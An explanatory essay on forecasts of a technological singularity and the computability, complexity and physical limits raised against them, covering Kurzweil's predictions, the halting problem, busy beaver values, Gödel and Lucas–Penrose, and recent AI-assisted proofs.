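# Limits of computation and forecasts of machine intelligence

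## What do forecasts of a singularity claim, and which limits are raised against them?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. In most versions of the idea, machines more intelligent than humans are the main cause. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google, has made the best-known forecast, which predicts machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and a singularity around 2045. Critics often appeal to limits on computation and prediction. Mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems, and many other problems seem to need impossibly long computations. Physics limits how much a given amount of matter and energy can compute, and future discoveries may be impossible to predict.

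The term is still in use. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathered views on the singularity from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Kurzweil and OpenAI head Sam Altman.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer by his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam recorded the conversation only in that one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) prints it as a quotation from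 von Neumann, but Ulam was summarizing the conversation and did not specify which of them had used the word.

The statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

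Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first in a 1986 novel and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Superhuman intelligence might emerge in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people working very closely with computers, or in human brains improved by biologists. It would then drive further progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in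 mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Kurzweil's 2005 book defines the singularity more broadly, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. It describes people merging with their machines more than being replaced by them. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

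The word "singularity" now covers several ideas. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* lists accelerating technological change (Kurzweil's sense), a limit on our ability to predict the future (Vinge's) and the intelligence explosion itself. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word for the explosion in *The Singularity*, which builds on Good's argument. These different meanings cause much misunderstanding, since evidence for steady acceleration is not yet evidence for an explosion.

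### Human level, acceleration and the singularity

Kurzweil's forecast bundles together three claims that could turn out differently.

One forecast is that a machine will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a date Kurzweil first gave in 1999 and has kept. His measure is the Turing test, in which a machine must hold a text conversation that nobody can tell from a human's. Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950 but left open how to run the test. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under much stricter rules than usual. Kurzweil thinks a machine that passes would already be far ahead of the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this to pass, because instant correct answers to any mathematics problem would reveal that it was a machine.

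Another claim, with no date attached, is that technological progress will keep accelerating. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade and inferred that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure can be reached by counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. If the pace doubles smoothly, the total is nearer 14,800. Either way, the conclusion depends far more on the assumption that the doubling continues for a hundred years than on the method of calculation.

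Kurzweil's remaining claim is that the singularity will arrive around 2045, which does not follow from the 2029 claim alone. According to the summary of the 2005 book in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil rejected the early 2030s as a date because the expansion of intelligence by then would not be profound enough. Kurzweil projects that by the mid-2040s, the computing capacity the world produces each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The date therefore depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose, and a different threshold on the same curve would give a different year. Kurzweil still holds to both dates, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026.

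Some people accept one claim and reject another. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years but argued that runaway growth was improbable. Walsh wrote that we might instead have to program much of that intelligence "painfully ourselves".

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) bases his claims on a theory of technical change, which he sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The theory starts from a feedback process in which engineers use the products of one stage of technology to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. For example, engineers with better computers design better computers faster. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up its development further. Kurzweil regards technology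 as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the law to both, though the measurements come mostly from information technology.

Progress with any particular method follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the method nears its natural limit. Kurzweil claims that a new method then takes over, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, which covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. On the chart, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time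 of his 2001 essay. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a somewhat longer doubling time of about sixteen months.

A small mathematical model accompanies the essay. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model has two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = aW.
- Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = bV.

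Together they give dW/dt = abW. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially, so W and V both do. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate itself rise over time, and calls the result "double exponential" growth. (The formula that the essay derives for this case has the square of time in its exponent, which is a slower curve. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the historical machines does have the double-exponential form.)

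To relate computing power to intelligence, Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. Kurzweil says that hardware this powerful is necessary but not sufficient, because intelligence also requires software, which he expects to come from studying the brain.

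### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the event horizon

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, typically because it grows without bound. Whether a technological singularity would resemble this depends on the type of growth. Walsh illustrates the difference with two functions of time. Exponential growth, such as 2^t, doubles at fixed intervals and is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth, such as 1/(1−t), reaches infinity at a finite date, here t = 1. At t = 0.9, the exponential function is about 1.87 and the hyperbolic one is 10. At t = 0.99, they are about 1.99 and 100. At t = 1, the exponential function is 2 and the hyperbolic one is undefined.

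The type of growth depends on the strength of the feedback. A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to its size, as in Kurzweil's basic model. If the rate is proportional to the square of its size, so that doubling the quantity quadruples the rate, the growth is hyperbolic. Double-exponential growth, like exponential growth and unlike hyperbolic growth, stays finite at every date.

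Kurzweil's 2005 book forecasts growth rates that stay finite but become so steep that they look vertical to unenhanced humans. In the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly objected to the book's use of exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere along its length, but answered that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from inside which no light escapes. Nothing is infinite at the horizon, but an observer outside cannot easily see past it, though one can still reason about what lies beyond, as physicists do about the inside of a black hole. On this account, a date is special because of the growth's effect on people. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, doubled from 10,000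 nodes to 20,000, while the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more lives even though it had the same shape on a chart.

This reply answers the simple objection that nothing in nature becomes infinite. But if the curve has no break, nothing in the mathematics distinguishes 2045 from other years, and the case for that year has to rest on judgments about how much computing is enough to transform human life. Walsh adds that growth that is exponential on one scale of intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has settled which scale is right.

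### The vocabulary of limits

Arguments about what computers cannot do use the idea of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that Turing described in 1936. A head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and when it stops. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a modern computer can.

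The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any definite step-by-step procedure can compute. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "definite procedure" is too informal a notion to use in a proof. A stronger version holds that a Turing machine could also work out whatever a human mind can. The two versions are easy to confuse, but someone may accept the ordinary thesis and reject the stronger one.

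P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of the input's size, such as its square. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that fast. One problem in NP is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding it up. But finding one in a list of 100 numbers by trying every selection could take 2^100 attempts, and a machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need about 40,000 years. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether the reverse is true. This open question is called P versus NP.

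Most hardness theorems describe the worst case, which is the hardest input of a given size. A problem can be very hard in the worst case even when most inputs that arise in practice are easy.

### Four kinds of limit, and what a limit can constrain

The objections fall into four groups. Some concern computability, since Turing machines cannot solve every problem and minds may be able to solve some that machines cannot. Others concern complexity, the time and memory that a solvable problem demands. Physical objections are based on the speed of light, the energy a computer needs and the heat it gives off. The last group concerns predictability, or whether anyone can forecast the discoveries on which a date like 2045 depends. Kurzweil had already answered versions of all four in a chapter of his 2005 book, part of which Alan reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*.

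A limit may affect whether something can happen, how fast it happens, or whether anyone can predict when. These are easy to confuse. A proof that machines can never do a certain thing is not evidence about how fast they will do everything else. An unpredictable discovery may come early or late, so not knowing the date is compatible with a singularity next year.

Vinge reports on a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about the computing power of the brain. Some put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. If computing power keeps doubling every sixteen months, closing that gap would take about 31 years. Kurzweil accordingly treats errors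 of this sort as shifting the forecast by relatively few years. Vinge, however, thought that if the higher estimate was right, engineers might fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware performance would level off, and the singularity might never come.

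## Do problems that no computer can solve keep machines below human intelligence?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that some clearly stated yes-or-no problems are undecidable, meaning that no single program answers them correctly for every input. Faster computers would not help, because the proof covers machines with unlimited time and memory. But the proof is only about machines, so it does not show that people can solve problems that machines cannot. Some critics' conclusion that machines can never match human intelligence depends on that further claim.

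### The halting problem

The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. The proof that no program can always give the answer is by contradiction.

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the problem. Given any program P and any input, H always stops and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
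2. The text of a program can itself serve as an input. A programmer could therefore use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of P and asks H whether P halts when it receives its own text.
3. D then does the opposite of what H predicts for P. If H answers "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that D runs forever, so H was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have answered that D halts, so H was wrong again.

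Either way H makes a mistake, which contradicts the first step, so no such program exists.

For every proposed halting-checker, this proof constructs a program on which the checker fails. It does not identify a program whose behavior nobody could ever work out. For any one program and input, either a program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is finding out which. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be correct and useful.

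Undecidable problems outnumber decidable ones. A yes-or-no problem about whole numbers amounts to an infinite list of answers, one for each number. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but we cannot number all the problems. Given any numbered list of problems, we can take the first problem's answer for 1, the second problem's answer for 2, and so on, and reverse each answer. This gives a problem that differs from every one on the list, so there are more problems than programs. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that Turing showed the two kinds to be equally numerous, but they are only if we count just the problems that can be stated in a finite text.

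### The busy beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced two simply defined functions that no program can compute, both known as busy beaver functions. They concern Turing machines that have n states (roughly, n rows in the table of rules), use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of zeros. Some of these machines run forever. Among those that stop, S(n) is the largest number of steps any machine takes, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s any machine leaves on the tape.

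If a program could compute S(n) for every n, it would solve the halting problem for these machines. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, we would run it for S(n) steps, and if it was still running after that, it would never halt. A program that computed any upper bound on S(n) would also work, so no computable function is an upper bound on S.

Mathematicians have nevertheless proved individual values of S. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" for the time being. Allen Brady published a proof of that value twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870.

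In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that runs for exactly that many steps. The hard part was to show that each of the other five-state machines, about 16.7 trillion in all, either stops no later or never stops. An online collaboration, made up mostly of people without academic posts, reduced these to 181,385,789 by leaving out machines that duplicate others. It then ran a series of programs on them, each able to settle the question for some family of machines. Most of these programs try to prove that a machine runs forever by finding a set of configurations that includes its starting point, contains no halting configuration, and is impossible for the machine to leave. Thirteen machines could not be settled by any of the programs and needed individual proofs. One of them falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

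A contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in the spring of 2024, written in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to translate the proof for all but two of the machines into Lean, another proof assistant. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly bulletin, records that the translation was complete by July 25.

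The six-state value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 unsolved machines as of October 30, 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. In the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on, each number is the previous one plus half of it, rounded down. Antihydra halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, this should never happen, but this probabilistic argument is not a proof. AI is speeding up work on other machines. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of a clear rise in solved machines in September to AI solvers.

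Kurzweil uses the busy beaver to argue that computers will do better than people at unsolvable problems, but the values he gives are wrong. He puts the number of 1s at 35 for six states, 22,961 for seven and about 10^43 for eight. The 35 is only a lower bound from 1964. When his book appeared in 2005, researchers already knew of a five-state machine that writes 4,098 ones and a six-state machine that writes more than 10^865, so all three figures were far too low. He also claims that the ten-state value has been determined, but it has not. Kurzweil was right, however, that progress on the problem would depend on computers, since nobody could have examined 181 million machines by hand.

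Small machines can also encode famous conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that goes through the even numbers and stops if it finds one greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A program that solved the halting problem could therefore settle both of these open problems.

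### Rice's theorem and self-improvement

The logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on its code or running time. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

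For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program multiplies two numbers correctly. To find out whether some program P halts on some input, write a new program that first runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then multiplies whatever two numbers the user has entered. If P halts, the new program multiplies correctly. If P runs forever, the new program never gets as far as multiplying. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P halts, and no program can do that in every case. The same trick works for other properties. (If a program that never answers has the property in question, apply the trick to the opposite property.)

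This seems to threaten Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Before replacing its own program, a machine would ideally check that the new one is better. If "better" means that the new program correctly answers every question the old one does and at least one more, then by Rice's theorem there is no general test for it.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can handle every program, but an intelligence explosion does not need one. A designer can instead choose programs whose behavior is easy to prove things about. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two mathematical proof checkers, each with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof.

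A designer can also test the old program and the new one by giving each an hour on each of a thousand problems and counting the correct answers. Rice's theorem does not apply to this trial, because the time limit guarantees that every run ends. The new program might still do worse on problems outside the sample, so the trial gives evidence rather than certainty. Human programmers have no general test either, yet they have improved software for decades with a mixture of proofs and trials.

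The theorem does mean that machines cannot have a guarantee that covers every possible redesign. After many changes that each passed a trial, a machine might accept one that made it worse in a way the trials missed. Careful testing to avoid this could slow an intelligence explosion, but it would not limit how intelligent the machines could become.

### Gödel's theorem

Five years before Turing's paper, the logician Kurt Gödel found a limit on what mathematicians can prove from a fixed set of axioms. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a simple rule. The rule allows "B" once "A" and "A implies B" have appeared. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical, and a program could find every valid proof by checking all possible texts in order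 of length.

Gödel's theorem follows from this in a few steps. Let F be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough to prove basic facts about programs. Assume that F is consistent, so that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Now write a program G that searches through all the proofs in F for a proof that G itself never halts, and stops if it finds one. (Programmers have standard techniques for letting a program refer to its own text.)

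If F contained a proof that G never halts, G would eventually find it and halt. F could then also prove that G halts, by retracing G's finitely many steps, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it contains no such proof and G searches forever, which makes "G never halts" a true statement that F cannot prove. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

If F includes basic arithmetic, the reasoning of the last paragraph can be carried out within F. F can therefore prove that if F is consistent, G never halts. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that G never halts, which a consistent F cannot do. Therefore, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

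The theorem limits which busy beaver values a theory can prove. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. If the theory is consistent, the machine never halts and the theory cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either. In February 2026 BusyBeaverWiki reported a 372-state machine that never halts, a fact that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove.

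### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine reasons about mathematics exactly as Lucas does. Everything the machine can prove belongs to some formal system F. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the corresponding program G never halts, which the machine can never prove. Lucas can therefore do something the machine cannot, and he can repeat the argument against any other machine.

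The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human mathematical understanding involves something that no computation can reproduce. He suggested that its source is undiscovered physics, perhaps at work in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

The most common objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that Lucas has not shown that he can tell what G does any better than the machine can. Gödel's reasoning shows that G never halts if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G never halts, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of his mathematical reasoning, so he has to know that his own reasoning is free of contradictions. People can be wrong about this. Gottlob Frege believed that the axioms of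 his system were basic laws of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A person might also be a machine without knowing which formal system describes them.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they accept as beyond doubt after careful reflection. Chalmers answered in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that we know everything we accept in this way is true. Under modest conditions, any reasoner, human or machine, who is certain of this can derive a contradiction. If so, the contradiction that Penrose derives from the idea that we are machines comes from that certainty, and would arise even if we were not machines.

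Some sentences also cause Lucas the same kind of trouble that G causes the machine, such as the philosopher C. H. Whiteley's example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas. Turing had argued in 1947 that Gödel's theorem applies to machines that never make mistakes, and that people do not demand this of an intelligent person. A machine that guesses, and is sometimes wrong, can assert that G never halts.

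Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of human thought is uncomputable. No such proof has won general acceptance, as the halting proof has, so he sees no logical reason why AI should not eventually match human intelligence. He also discusses Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue against human-level AI on the grounds that the brain is difficult to model. Rapaport sets physical obstacles aside, and the failure of the known arguments for impossibility does not show when human-level AI will arrive.

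Even if Penrose were right about the brain, his argument would apply only to machines that compute as Turing machines do. Kurzweil replies that there is no evidence for quantum computing in microtubules, and that engineers could in any case build machines that use quantum effects. The second point does not fully answer Penrose, whose theory requires physics that no computer can simulate. An ordinary quantum computer solves some problems faster than a Turing machine but cannot solve undecidable ones. Still, if brains did exploit an uncomputable physical process, engineers might learn to exploit it too.

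### Minds as hypercomputers

The logician Selmer Bringsjord, whom Rapaport names as his opponent in a planned debate book, has a different way of exempting people from Turing's theorem. Bringsjord suggests that minds are hypercomputers, able to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. In 2012 he and two co-authors used the idea against a premise of Chalmers's argument for the singularity, which is that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They made three suppositions:

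- Human minds are more powerful than Turing machines.
- AI is no more powerful than a Turing machine.
- The process of creating AI is itself one that a Turing machine could carry out.

If all three are true, AI can never reach the human level.

Their example of a more powerful machine was the infinite-time Turing machine, which Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. It can complete infinitely many steps and then continue computing, so it could solve the ordinary halting problem. The machine would simulate a program, write a 1 in a reserved square if the program stopped, and check that square after infinitely many steps.

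Bringsjord and his co-authors needed only to show that their three suppositions are consistent with one another. From this they inferred that Chalmers's premise is not certain. They are right, but few predictions about technology are certain in this sense. They concluded that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith, not that it will never happen.

Michael Anissimov, who defends the idea of a singularity, asked what grounds there are for thinking that people are hypercomputers. He argued that decades of cognitive science support the simpler hypothesis that the brain works like a massively parallel Turing machine, and that the alternative resembles earlier beliefs that humans are exempt from the laws governing the rest of nature. Vinge objected to the standard of proof, writing that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics and that people who plan for the future have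 to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He thought the hardest thing to accept was that a computer could run a mind equal to a human's. Once one did, he argued, running that mind much faster would give a weak form of superhuman intelligence.

Anissimov's evidence does not rule out hypercomputation, and it is hard to see what evidence could. A record of correct answers could not prove that someone was a hypercomputer either, because people answer only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and for any finite list of correct answers there is a program that stores them. Someone who reliably answered difficult halting questions without any method would give us a reason to take the idea seriously, but no such person is known. The people who settled the five-state busy beaver used programs and proofs, and in the six-state case they got stuck on problems their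 programs had also failed to solve.

Kurzweil (1992) made a similar point much earlier in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, noting that no human had solved one of Turing's unsolvable problems, or at least that no one had proved they had. In his 2005 book he writes that humans are "no more capable of universally solving" such problems than machines are. People make educated guesses and use rules of thumb that sometimes work. Machines can do the same, and often search faster and more thoroughly.

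Kurzweil combines this reply with an argument for the stronger version of the Church–Turing thesis, which applies the limits of Turing machines to human thought. He argues that the brain consists of matter and energy, which obey natural laws. Mathematics can describe those laws, and algorithms can simulate the mathematics to any degree of precision, so algorithms can simulate thought. Penrose would reject the step from natural laws to algorithms, so the argument assumes what he disputes. But Kurzweil's first reply does not depend on this argument. Whatever the laws of physics turn out to be, a critic who wants to show that undecidable problems keep machines below human intelligence has to produce a problem that people can solve in general and machines cannot.

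### AI proofs of famous conjectures

Machines did very well at research mathematics in 2026, although one might expect them to do badly if mathematical insight is uncomputable. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a report that Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

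In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the number of primes fluctuates. He thought it very likely that all the zeros in a certain strip of the complex plane lie on a single line, but he did not prove it. This conjecture is called the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic published a related result, which did not settle the hypothesis, in a paper with Claude as its author. The paper credits Claude with the argument and its verification. A human, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended byproduct of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself.

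Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians and an Anthropic employee, released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20, made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work toward the right counterpart of that setting. Then, he wrote, "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem. Stepanov's method relies on counting zeros with multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a very long chain of theta lifts, a tool for moving between different families of functions in number theory. Alpöge lists this among dozens of contributions that amazed him.

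He published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after making four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
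- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Understanding the proof will take longer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, but later said that was a joke.

None of these results refutes Penrose's claim about what is computable in principle. His argument concerns statements that a given system cannot prove, such as "G never halts", so a proof inside the system does not test it. The Riemann proof is a derivation in Lean's formal system. A program that checked all possible texts in order of length would eventually find it, though not in any realistic time, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out machines finding such proofs. The proof does settle one case of the halting problem,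 because it implies that the 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis never halts.

The results do count against the practical conclusion that machines will stay behind human mathematicians because they lack uncomputable insight. People had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. If people have a faculty that computers lack, it had not been enough to find a proof, and Claude made many of the decisive steps without it.

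A defender of Penrose could answer that the insight came from Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. This defense may be right about the Riemann hypothesis, but it is less persuasive for the results that OpenAI obtained from a single prompt. Even for the Riemann proof, Alpöge credits Claude with ideas as well as routine calculation.

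De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection, that people must be able to share a proof and gain insight from it, and that the AI proofs do not qualify. On this definition, machines may still lack the understanding that Penrose had in mind. But they can evidently establish that difficult mathematical statements are true, and a forecast of superhuman machines is primarily about what machines will be able to do.

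The way mathematicians checked the Riemann proof also bears on Lucas's claim that people can see their own consistency. Two of the checkers are guaranteed to accept no false proofs, but that guarantee depends on set theory. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust set theory because its axioms seem plausible and nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of use. A machine could trust it for the same good reasons.

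## Do problems that take too long to solve keep machines from surpassing people?

Almost every problem people want computers to solve is decidable, but a program guaranteed to finish may still need longer than the age of the universe. Some critics of singularity forecasts argue that the important problems are like this, and get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponentially improving computers would make little progress. Some problems do get harder this quickly, but they limit people as well as machines, and machines could still do far better than people within those limits.

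### Twenty doublings of computing power

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size n, which is the standard for P, and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, as 2^n does. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) compares this difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

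Suppose that computing power doubles twenty times, which would take about 27 years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months. Computers would then be 2^20 times as powerful, or about a million times. How much this helps depends on the problem. Take a computer that can only just handle inputs of size 100:

- If the time grows as n², the largest input it can handle grows by the square root of a million, or about 1,000 times, to 100,000.
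- If the time grows as n³, the largest input grows by the cube root of a million, or 100 times, to 10,000.
- If the time grows as 2^n, each doubling of computing power pays for one more unit of input, so the largest input grows from 100 to 120.

Some methods are even worse. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post statement that a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 cities. There are about 2.6 × 10^19 such routes, so the figure is about right for a laptop that tries them all at 800 million per second. A laptop a million times faster could try every route through only 26 cities in 1,000 years.

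The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm for it would give us an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP and prove that P = NP. 3-SAT is also NP-hard. It is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition requires at least one of three true-or-false variables to have a given value. NP-hard problems that are also in NP, such as 3-SAT, are called NP-complete. No one has found an efficient algorithm for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

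In 1956, Gödel wrote to von Neumann about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols (Aaronson 2017, *P ?= NP*). Checking every possible text always works but takes exponential time. Gödel pointed out that if a machine could decide the question in time proportional to n or n², machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

### Walsh's argument and Naam's

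Complexity is one of Walsh's reasons for doubting runaway growth. He argues that even exponential improvements in computers cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. He concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI researchers often get around it with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually give good answers but don't guarantee them. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects that a superhuman intelligence still could not solve some problems well, or even approximately.

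This implies slow growth in machine intelligence only if making a machine more intelligent is itself one of the hard problems. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who has taught at Singularity University, argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that it probably is. He compares designing intelligence to computational chemistry, which is still difficult even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists began using computers in the 1950s. Solving the Schrödinger equation, which describes atoms and molecules exactly, is impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, take time that grows as the square of the size of the system.

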